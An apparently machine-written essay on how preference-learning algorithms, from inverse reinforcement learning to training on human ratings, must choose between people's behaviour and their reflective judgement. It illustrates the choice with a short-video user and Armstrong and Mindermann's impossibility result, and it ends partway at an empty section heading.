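# When Behaviour and Considered Judgement Conflict: The Normative Assumptions in Algorithms That Learn Preferences

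## What the algorithm sees and what it has to decide

Preference learning methods use machine learning to infer what people want from what they do or say, then treat the result as a goal to pursue. Video feeds use these methods to choose the next clip, and chatbot companies use them to steer models towards answers that people rate highly. But people often do one thing and, when they think about it, wish they had done another. When that happens, any system that uses these methods to help them cannot follow both their behaviour and their considered judgement.

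Suppose a user of a short-video app watches for thirty minutes each night, then either closes the app or continues. Over a month she continues on 24 nights out of 30. Every week she also says she wishes she had stopped.

Perhaps she values stopping, because she wants the sleep more than the next clip, and gives in to a weakness at minute thirty. In that case, the 24 nights are mistakes. Or perhaps she values continuing, because she enjoys the videos and thinks they are worth the late night, and says what sounds respectable when somebody asks. The algorithm should then discount her weekly remark.

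Platforms often have less to go on than this, because their logs contain a lot of behaviour and few words. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), which uses data from the short-video platform Kuaishou, found that over 95% of users report fewer than 1% of the videos they watch. The behaviour is also a noisy signal. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out that the length of a video affects how long people watch it, and that surveys can reveal interest which watch time, likes and shares miss. An algorithm that uses the most plentiful data therefore gives more weight to behaviour, even if no one has argued that it should.

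### The terms of the problem

A *policy* fully describes what a person does in each situation, including what she says. The user's policy has two entries so far. At minute thirty she continues four times in five, and at the end of the week she expresses regret. A *reward function* represents what she wants in numbers. It might give stopping a 1 and continuing a 0, or the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. They write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. Any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it.

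At least two pairs of p and R fit the video case. In the first, R favours stopping, and under p the person fails to act on R on 24 nights but reports it truthfully at the weekend. In the second, R favours continuing, and under p the person acts on R on most nights but is not fully truthful about it in conversation. Both pairs produce the same behaviour over the month.

A *value* is something a person wants or cares about, which the algorithm should help to bring about. A *bias* is a systematic departure of behaviour or judgement from what would serve her values. A slip of the thumb is not systematic, because it is as likely to close the app as to keep it open, but a weakness for the next clip is, because it pushes her the same way every night. Under this definition, nobody can call the 24 nights a bias without first taking a view on what she values, which is what the algorithm is meant to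 learn.

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, when he proposed to "start anew" and define preference through choice, without reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the basic rule that a consumer who takes x when she could have had y reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's weak axiom adds that she should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

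The video user breaks the axiom within the month. Both options were open to her on all 30 nights, and she took each of them at least six times. Either the nights differ in ways the log doesn't record, such as an early start the next day, or her choices are partly random. An economist testing the theory can just record a violation, but a recommender still has to do something at minute thirty.

Whether a user's choices can conflict with her preferences depends on what a revealed preference is. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences are only constructs that redescribe behaviour, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena, like the electrons of physics. For a strict behaviourist, the user cannot choose against her preferences, so there is no conflict, only a policy that includes an unusual choice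 at the weekend. According to the encyclopedia, most economists did not follow Samuelson that far. A designer who wants to speak of weakness cannot do so either, and has to treat choices as evidence of something else, evidence that can mislead.

A *stated preference* is one that a person reports in words, with or without much thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to interpret such a report: as verbal behaviour, or as introspection by someone with privileged access to her own mind. The dispute about the weekly remark is almost entirely about which interpretation to adopt. A *reflective judgement* is what a person endorses after considering the matter under certain conditions, which theories of ideal reflection specify differently. The weekly remark is a stated preference, but it may not qualify as a reflective judgement under any of these theories, especially if the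 user gives it in four seconds to a pop-up window.

### From behaviour to an objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The designer records situations and actions, assumes a planner, and searches for the reward function that best reproduces the record when it passes through that planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper of 2000 that set out the problem, Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour. A perfect optimiser with a fixed and unequal ranking of two options would never split them 24 to 6, so many later methods assume *noisy rationality*, on which a person chooses better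 options more often but with random error. In the usual version the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(continue) = exp R(continue) / (exp R(continue) + exp R(stop))

Setting the left-hand side to 24/30 gives R(continue) − R(stop) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Continuing therefore has the higher reward, the six early nights count as noise, and a recommender that maximises this reward will try to keep her watching. The calculation does not include the weekly remark.

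Training on human ratings begins with answers to questions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which clip they preferred. The team fitted a reward function to the answers with the same exponential formula, summing the reward over each clip, and trained the program to maximise the fitted reward while further comparisons came in. They also allowed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however clear the choice. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to chatbots. About 40 hired contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's outputs. The team fitted a reward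 function to predict the rankings and trained the model against it. The paper describes the target as the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and researchers.

Now suppose the video platform used ratings, and asked the user every Sunday to compare an evening of watching that ended after thirty minutes with one that ran on. If her answers match what she says she wants, she picks the shorter evening, and the fitted reward ranks stopping above continuing. The formula and the user are the same, but the objective has reversed because the designer fitted a different part of her policy. The formula's allowance for random answers does not correct for this, because it spreads errors evenly over both options, while a weakness for the next clip or a wish to give respectable answers always biases her towards one of them.

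### Why a forecaster can ignore the question

Someone who only wants a forecast doesn't need to choose between the two decompositions. An advertiser who wants to know whether the user will still be watching at minute thirty-one needs the 80% figure, and either decomposition gives it. The same is true of a forecast of what she will say on Sunday. Some philosophers of economics defend ignoring the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Thoma and Vredenburgh, who argue that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box, given what they want their models for.

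A system that acts for her has no such freedom. Suppose the app closes itself after thirty minutes. If she values stopping, it has given her what she wanted on 24 nights when she would otherwise have continued; if she values continuing, it has spoiled those evenings. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the point by assuming that the observer knows a person's policy perfectly. Further observation then adds nothing, and they prove that the policy does not determine a single decomposition. To choose one, the designer needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption that observation cannot supply and that favours one decomposition over others with the same predictions.

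### What a system could align with

Whether to trust behaviour or reflection is part of a wider choice about what an AI system should align with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six options. The right-hand column applies each to the video case.

| Target | What the system does | At minute thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Stops if she has set a limit; otherwise has no guidance |
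| Expressed intentions | What she means by what she tells it | Takes "a few videos before bed" as a request to leave time for sleep |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Plays the next video |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Stops if her regret would survive good information and clear thought |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Stops if the lost sleep harms her more than the videos benefit her |
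| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Weighs her welfare, her freedom and the claims of other people |

Gabriel finds problems with most of these. A system that follows instructions may do exactly what it was told, with bad results, as happened when King Midas got his wish. Intentions capture meaning better but can be irrational or misinformed. Data on revealed preferences are accessible and let a system react in real time. But choices cover only the situations people actually meet, and people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a steep discounting of the future. People also learn to want less when they have had little. Informed preferences remove errors caused by missing facts and bad reasoning. But the designer must apply a corrective filter to the preferences he observes, so the method is no longer strictly empirical, and even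 a fully informed person may want to harm herself. Interests deal with that problem but leave open how to trade one person's good against another's.

Gabriel favours aligning systems with moral values, which cover more than a person's own wants. He prefers them because principles can let the user direct the system while limiting what it may do, though someone has to choose those principles.

The conflict in the video case is mainly between revealed and informed preferences. The weekly remark is evidence of what the user would want if she were informed and thinking clearly, rather than an item on the list itself, and its strength as evidence depends on how she came to make it. Gabriel also argues that no record of people's choices, however large, can establish what a system ought to do, since people can be mistaken.

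### The opening case for each side

One argument for trusting behaviour is that the user loses sleep by watching until one in the morning, whereas she can say she regrets it without giving anything up, and may get some credit for saying so. The Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* makes a very strong version of the argument, claiming that we can deduce from a person's action that he acted to satisfy his most highly valued preferences. There is also a moral argument that she is an adult and is entitled to decide how to spend her evening. A system that overrules her in the name of her better judgement replaces her choice with its designer's view of that judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that paternalism is hard to avoid once other people decide which of a person's preferences count.

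The moral argument seems to me the sturdier of the two.

The argument from cost fits a shop, where the buyer pays at the till. It fits a video app less well, because the viewer at minute thirty won't feel the consequences of continuing until the next morning, and if the app starts the next clip by itself, continuing requires no action. Twenty-four nights of not closing the app are therefore weaker evidence of preference than 24 purchases. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a listener who wants calm music for work. She picks the first track deliberately, but then autoplay takes over and her impulsive side determines how long it runs.

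The argument for reflection is that it can correct impulse and ignorance. On Sunday no clip is about to start, and the user knows how the mornings after felt, which she did not know at minute thirty. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) favours her Sunday judgement on these grounds, treating the preferences of the long-run self as the person's "actual" preferences and the impulsive ones as an obstacle to them. The paper rightly presents this as a perspective it adopts, since no data in the video case would compel anyone to adopt it. Ignoring reflection could still do serious harm. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Anwar and Hardt showing that a recommender can exploit the gap between temptation and welfare by steering people to options that hold their attention and leave them dissatisfied.

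But time away from the videos also dulls the user's memory of enjoying them, so on Sunday she may underrate what she got from those evenings as easily as she overrated the next clip when she chose it. Her regret has a claim to overrule 24 choices only if it actually corrects for impulse or ignorance, and one sentence a week is weak evidence that it does.

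## Why more observation cannot settle the matter

One sentence a week may be weak evidence, but collecting more would not settle what the user wants. The platform could log her evenings for ten years, add data on her sleep, and ask her about every clip, and it would still have less information than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. That observer knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, and still cannot determine what she wants.

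### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The setting consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and a probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. A reward function R gives every combination of situation and action a score between −1 and 1. A policy π picks one action for every situation. Because a situation can include everything that has happened so far, such a policy can reproduce the behaviour of somebody who seems to choose at random, like the video user with her 24 late nights and six early ones. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

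The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π whether R favours stopping, continuing or something unrelated to the phone. Conversely, any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function. The user's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce it under any reward function.

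A planner that ignores what a person wants is hardly a planner, so a designer would want to reject it. But he would be relying on his beliefs about people, since the log contains no evidence against it. He would also still have to choose between the two ordinary readings of the video case, because both have planners that anyone would recognise. Either she is weak-willed at night and honest on Sunday, or she is content at night and only being polite on Sunday.

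Putting probabilities on the two readings does not help. Suppose the designer starts out 70% confident that she is weak and honest, and 30% confident that she is content and polite. Both readings predict the log equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves him at 70 and 30, and ten more years of the same leave him there too. To say how well a reward function explains a policy, he has to average over planners:

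P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over every planner p. The behaviour cannot supply the weights P(p), and without them the left-hand side has no value.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to a reward function, or doubling it, changes nothing about which behaviour is best. There is also an ambiguity that survives when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) fixes a noisily rational planner, the person's discount factor β and the way the world responds to her actions, and shows that behaviour still determines the reward only up to "shaping". Take any function V of the situation, and replace r(s, a) by

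r(s, a) + β E[V(next situation)] − V(s)

Along any sequence of situations, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point, so the same behaviour is best under both rewards. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers reached this result separately, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This ambiguity does little harm as long as the system works in the world where it watched the person, because it would do the same things under either reward. When the planner is unknown, however, rewards that fit the same behaviour can be exact opposites.

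### How much a wrong reading can cost

Regret is the gap between the best return available under a reward function and the return that a system's policy gets. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved a bound on regret for agents that see only a falsified version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann extend it to a system that sees only a distorted version of ideal behaviour. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could incur.

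The video case shows why. Let R score an evening that stops at thirty minutes as 1 and an evening that runs on as −1, so that −R reverses these scores. An app that always closes at thirty minutes has a regret of 0 under R and 2 under −R. An app that decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 under each. Whatever the probability that the app closes, its two expected regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more, which is half the maximum. The general proof applies the same argument to the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and to the negative of that function.

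*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a version of this argument that sets a minimum error rate. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's life but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on the archive alone will pick the wrong action at least half the time in at least one of them. The procedure chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds, and the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one. A longer archive of the same kind does not change this bound.

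These worst-case bounds rule out a policy that is safe on every reading, but a designer with good reason to think one reading much more likely than another can still expect to do well. Most of the novelty in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper lies outside the regret bound. One reviewer thought the bound so similar to the 2017 theorem that the paper should emphasise it less and the discussion of simplicity more.

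### Why simplicity does not remove the wrong answers

Choosing the simplest compatible pair may not give a designer an acceptable one. In most of science, researchers can choose a simple hypothesis from the countless ones that fit the data, just as they draw a simple curve through the points on a graph when infinitely many would fit. But Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that nobody would accept and that are close to the simplest available. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question.

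One pairs the *indifferent planner*, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another pairs the *greedy planner*, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. The third negates both the greedy planner and its reward function, so that the person always takes the action she likes least. The table compares these three with the two ordinary readings.

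| Pair | What the user wants | How her behaviour comes about | What a system that serves her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and honest | To stop at thirty minutes | She gives in on 24 nights and tells the truth on Sunday | Close the app |
| Content and polite | To continue | She does so on most nights and says the respectable thing on Sunday | Play the next video |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
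| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | To continue on exactly those 24 nights, stop on the other six, and express regret on Sunday | She succeeds every time | Leave everything as it is |
| Negated greedy pair | The opposite of all this | She fails every time | Close the app on the 24 nights, keep it playing on the six, and keep her from expressing regret |

The proof that the last three pairs are simple compares each of them with π. Adding a few lines to a program for π turns it into a program for any of these degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest program for π. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward function gives π back, so even the simplest compatible pair cannot be much shorter than that program. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if these conversions never add more than c bits, for some small number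 c. In a reasonable language, each of the three pairs is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

They prove a similar result about opposites. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that acts on R as p would act on −R. If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then so is (−p, −R), since the two minus signs cancel, and its complexity is about the same. So even if the designer found the right pair, there would be another, about as simple, in which the user wants the exact opposite.

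Both results are theorems, given the definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair a sensible person would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for it in three ways.

The first argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain details that the degenerate pairs don't. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A reasonable planner has to specify the size of this effect for each person and each kind of good, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

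Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements about rationality vary. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. If the right pair depends on judgements like these, it contains information that is not in the behaviour. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule to separate aims from errors without finding one.

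The conjecture could still be false. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to write down a person's policy, because the policy is very complex too. If brains hold something like aims and work out actions from them, the shortest program that behaves like the user might well contain a reasonable pair. The variation in human judgement does not rule this out, since people also disagreed for centuries about the laws of motion. A better argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair gives the size of the person's mistake in every situation as well as her behaviour. But this assumes that no short program could extract those sizes from the behaviour, which is close to the point in dispute. The reviewer first called the corresponding assumption in the submitted paper strong and unjustified, but accepted the explanation given in reply.

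The theorems may also treat a ten-bit gap in complexity as negligible, but under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so that gap means odds of about a thousand to one. This matters most for the degenerate pairs. It probably matters less for the opposites, where the gap may be close to zero. A programmer can turn a planner that looks for the highest score into its negative by replacing "highest" with "lowest", and a reward function that counts sleep as good is no shorter than one that counts it as bad. So even if the conjecture fails, a simplicity prior does little to distinguish what the user wants from its reverse.

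Patching the measure of simplicity has not worked so far. A designer can exclude the three degenerate pairs by name, but similar pairs remain, such as one that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest. That mixture also satisfies a rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before, and the other two pairs also remain simple if the planner can read the reward function's code.

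### Her words are behaviour too

This argument also applies to the weekly remark, which is part of π. Every row of the table accounts for both the remark and the nights. If the platform asks the user whether she meant what she said, her reply also becomes part of π.

To learn anything from a statement, a system needs a model of how statements come from preferences. The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Armstrong's (2016) post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, described the standard approach, in which the designer specifies how a person's words and actions depend on what she wants and the system uses that model to update its beliefs. He added that specifying such a model is very difficult. The simplest model assumes that people mean what they say. In Armstrong's counterexample, a gunman orders someone to say that she is perfectly happy. Most people would conclude that she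 is lying, but a system that assumes she is rational and means what she says would conclude that she enjoys the threat.

Assuming that what the user says on Sunday is true still helps the designer. It rules out the content-and-polite reading, as well as the indifferent and greedy pairs, on which she has no wish to have stopped. The weak-and-honest reading and the negated greedy pair remain. On both, she wanted to stop on all 24 nights, but they disagree about the other six, when she closed the app. On the negated pair, she wishes she hadn't closed it. One more assumption, such as that people don't get everything wrong, rules out the negated pair. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable declarations among the things that could tell two such worlds apart, but a designer cannot learn from the declarations alone that they are reliable.

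Experiments have the same limitation. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives her a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. She bids more for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sweet", than for dark, which he calls "sour", and she bids higher after he has mentioned a high number. She may prefer milk chocolate, she may prefer dark but be swayed by the words, or she may enjoy a chocolate more when it has a nicer description. The number may bias her, or she may enjoy naming a figure close to one she has just heard. Combining the three explanations of the first pattern with the two of the second gives six pairs of planner and reward, all of which produce the same bids.

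Letting the bidder choose the number that the auctioneer mentions would not settle whether the number biases her or she likes to name figures near it. If she does like naming nearby figures, she should choose a low number, so that she gets that satisfaction and pays less. A random choice would presumably mean that the number had been biasing her. But a defender of the rational reading could reply that she also finds it rewarding to pick at random when someone invites her to pick. Armstrong argues that this reply looks contrived only to people who already assume that bidders want money, are fairly good at getting it, and either notice the anchor or think it irrelevant. He believes that these assumptions are true of people, but an observer who did not start with them would not learn them from the bids.

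### The gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless an extra premise connects them. The behaviour is the "is", and the reward function, as the thing a system should pursue, is the "ought". The comparison works well for the final step, from what the user does to what the app should do, but less well for the earlier step of inferring what she cares about. Whether she cares more about sleep or about videos may be a plain fact about her mind, as the mentalists hold. The theorem is compatible both with this view and with the view that there is no such fact, because it shows only that her behaviour does not determine the answer.

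Scientific theories can also be impossible to tell apart by observation, but choosing between them need not matter in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever favour Einstein's theory over this one, and an engineer who believed in the angels would calculate the same orbits and launch the same satellites. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, yet a system that adopts one will treat her quite differently from a system that adopts the other.

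Readers of the post gave two examples. A man who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or he may prefer not to drink it but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helpful system would wean him off. The same man does not take heroin, but a system might infer that anyone who tried it would want more, and that his abstinence is therefore a mistake. In both examples, the competing explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing him for longer would not show which is correct.

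According to another comment under the post, the choice between Einstein and the angels would matter to somebody who cared about the welfare of angels. A system built to serve a person's preferences is in the same position, because those preferences are the hidden part of the theory, and the predictions do not depend on them.

### What kind of assumption is missing

The normative assumption needed in addition to observation can concern the planner ("people who have just woken up are bad at judging how tired they will be"), the reward function ("nearly everybody wants to avoid pain"), or the link between the two ("what she says calmly and without an audience is true"). It need not be a moral principle, and most useful assumptions sound like common-sense psychology. They count as normative because they determine when a system should go along with a person's behaviour and when it should treat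 that behaviour as a mistake.

People can give reasons for such assumptions, test them against their other beliefs and drop them, so the assumptions are not arbitrary. Once a designer has made a few, observation becomes informative again. If the designer assumes that the user tells the truth on Sundays, every Sunday adds evidence about which evenings she regrets and how much. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will let a system infer the rest from enough data, but nobody has yet shown how small the set can be.

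### Assuming a kind of planner

The most common reply is to restrict the planners in advance, and most working methods do this. The restriction works, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much the result depends on which one the designer picks. If he assumes only that a person learns from experience until she no longer does noticeably worse than she could have, her behaviour reveals which action she prefers in each situation, but generally not how she ranks the others. If he assumes noisy rationality, he can limit the error in the whole reward function. But a person who fitted this model exactly would have to know the exact value of each option before choosing imperfectly among them, and the paper concedes that people with limited minds do not work this way.

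Neither assumption is neutral in the video case. If the user learns until she stops making costly errors, she will by definition end up doing what is best for her, so 24 late nights out of 30 would be strong evidence that watching is best. But this assumes that experience removes errors like her weakness at minute thirty, which is what the designer wanted to find out.

A restriction on the reward function can serve the same purpose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis that assumes the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then infers from the serves what players believe about their own chances. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption about professionals in a match, but there is no equally safe assumption about the reward someone gets from watching videos.

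In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and work around it with a method that needs no model of human error. They train a network on tasks where the reward is already known, so that it learns to predict the reward from behaviour, however clumsy or indirect. They prove that with enough data the method infers rewards as accurately as the evidence allows. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it did so even from very poor demonstrations.

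This is an advance for robotics, where an experimenter can tell a volunteer which object to pick up and so knows the volunteer's goal. The method also needs people to behave the same way during training as later. For the video user, somebody would first have to collect training data on people when both their true wishes and how they spent their evenings were known. Each label would reflect a view about which evenings were mistakes, and the network would learn that view and apply it consistently.

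### Looking inside the decision

The theorem concerns behaviour, and two programs can behave alike while working differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, which ends the hand with a comparison of cards.

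She calls. She may want money and expect to win, based on the odds she has worked out from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that he must have the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both lead to a call.

Suppose we could read Alice's program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We could then tell from the code which Alice wants to win money.

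The reader, however, relies on the names of the variables. Suppose that, in the version that uses the cards, the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is really Alice's estimate of her chance of losing, and that she is terrible at reading cards. She still calls when it is above a half, so with the same code she is now trying to lose. A brain has no labels of this kind. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain imaging could help a little, by showing how a brain handles particular concepts, and tools that trace the inner workings of neural networks might do the same for programs. But a researcher needs a theory of what preferences and beliefs do in order to call one pattern of activity a preference and another a belief, and a brain may not keep the two separate.

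A more ordinary way to learn what Alice wants would be to watch her in other situations, such as a hand in which she has seen Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* discusses this objection. Watching her would work in practice, but only because we assume that she wants roughly the same things from one hand to the next and that a player who can see the cards knows who is winning. Without those assumptions, a second hand would only show us more of her policy.

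### Borrowing human judgement

People constantly infer one another's aims, usually well enough to get by, which seems to conflict with the claim that the inference is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to humans too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A comment on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* suggests that aliens without those assumptions, seeing how many profitable trades humans pass up, could infer that we don't want to be rich. Most people would not think to conclude this, because they take for granted that others overlook things.

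It is hard to establish how well people actually read one another. If the test is whether we can predict what our friends will do, success is no evidence for any particular decomposition, since every row of the table predicts equally well. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us to predict it, from working out what someone wants in order to give it to her. A stance that is good for one may be poor for the other. If the test is instead whether our friends agree with our reading of them, we are relying on what they say. Anyone who appeals to everyday success is therefore assuming that the judgements people share are also correct, or at least that a system ought to go by them. That assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't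 help where people disagree, as they do about late nights and phones.

Even shared judgements are hard to write down. People easily recognise a moment of weakness, just as they recognise a face, but can't state the rule they use. Language models offer a way round this problem because they are trained on an enormous amount of human commentary about what people wanted and when they were being foolish. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* proposes using them for this purpose. The designer would no longer have to specify every bias, and could instead instruct the system to treat as a mistake whatever people, or psychologists, generally regard as one.

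In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested something similar on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 to 26. Anyone who wants more money would choose the same way, so the choices do not show that people like Tenits better. When asked for their own preferences, the models still favoured whichever currency people had chosen. In every session, GPT-4o's written answers interpreted the choices as a preference for one of the currencies. A model that makes this error confuses a choice with a preference where an attentive reader would not.

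In another test, the models read research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then decided whether to accept a series of bets. A score of 1 means that losses and gains weigh the same. GPT-4o scored about 1.09 without reading any research. After reading about a review that reported strong loss aversion, it became more loss averse even though the review described this as a bias. It scored 1.79 after reading the summary and 1.52 after reading the full text. After reading a different review that found almost no loss aversion, it scored 1.04.

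These results damage the proposal less than they seem to. The models were instructed to answer using only the text they were given, which may account for part of the copying. The test also measured the models' choices, and a model that bets like a loss-averse person might still explain correctly, if asked, why the bets are a mistake. Both models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o decide on several related options together, much of the effect disappeared. The results do show that a designer should check whether a model separates preferences from errors before relying on it to do so.

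Even if a model passed every such test, its answers would reflect human assumptions, and the designer would still have to decide whether to adopt them. For clear cases this may be the most practical of the four replies, because the designer can run hundreds of examples through the model and see which it classifies as mistakes. He cannot examine his own intuitions as thoroughly. The video user's case is not clear, because the text a model learns from includes writing by many people who regret their late nights and many who resent being told how to spend them. Later training on human ratings shifts the model's answers towards the raters' views. If a designer asks the model whether 24 late nights are a mistake, the answer will depend on the normative assumptions of the people whose writing and ratings shaped the model.

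## Choosing a model of human error

If the planner can be anything, behaviour is compatible with every reward function. A designer learning from behaviour therefore has to assume in advance how people get from what they want to what they do. He can fix a single planner, or allow a small family of them, such as planners with different degrees of present bias, and use the data to select one. He can also train a network to imitate the planner if he already knows something about the reward or about how rational the person is. Each of these methods will produce an answer about what the video user wants, but different methods can produce opposite answers.

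### Noisy rationality

Most methods fix the planner as noisy rationality. The full formula adds a parameter β, the person's sensitivity to reward:

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

She picks at random when β = 0 and picks the better option almost every time when β is large. When a choice has later consequences, the designer replaces R(A) with the total reward the person can expect after choosing A.

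The probability depends only on β times the difference between the two rewards. For the video user this product is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the difference in reward is 1.39 if β = 1 and 0.69 if β = 2. In both cases, continuing has a higher inferred reward than stopping. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that if the designer is wrong only about β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly.

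Standard training on pairwise human ratings uses a version of the same formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, to fit a score to each answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that using the model does not mean claiming that human values are literally a single number. Raising the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount does not change any predicted preference, so the ratings do not show whether the best answer is any good.

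Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning human biases, defended noisy rationality in an interview with Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. On his view, a usable model has to give every action a decent probability and make better actions more likely, and noisy rationality is a reasonable way to do both. But he expects it to go wrong when people make systematic mistakes. The model treats errors as random and independent, so it makes it very unlikely that someone would repeat the same mistake every time. If someone does, a reward function on which she wanted the result fits her behaviour much better.

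Skalse and Abate's theorems support the defence only under a condition. In every situation, the person must take each action some of the time and the best action most often. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will then find a reward function with the right best policies, even if she is not noisily rational. Without that condition it has no such guarantee, and an algorithm that assumes perfect optimality has none if its model is wrong at all. The video user, who continues four nights in five, meets the condition if continuing is best for her but not if stopping is. The designer would therefore have to know which is best before he could rely on the theorem.

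### Ratings that lean one way

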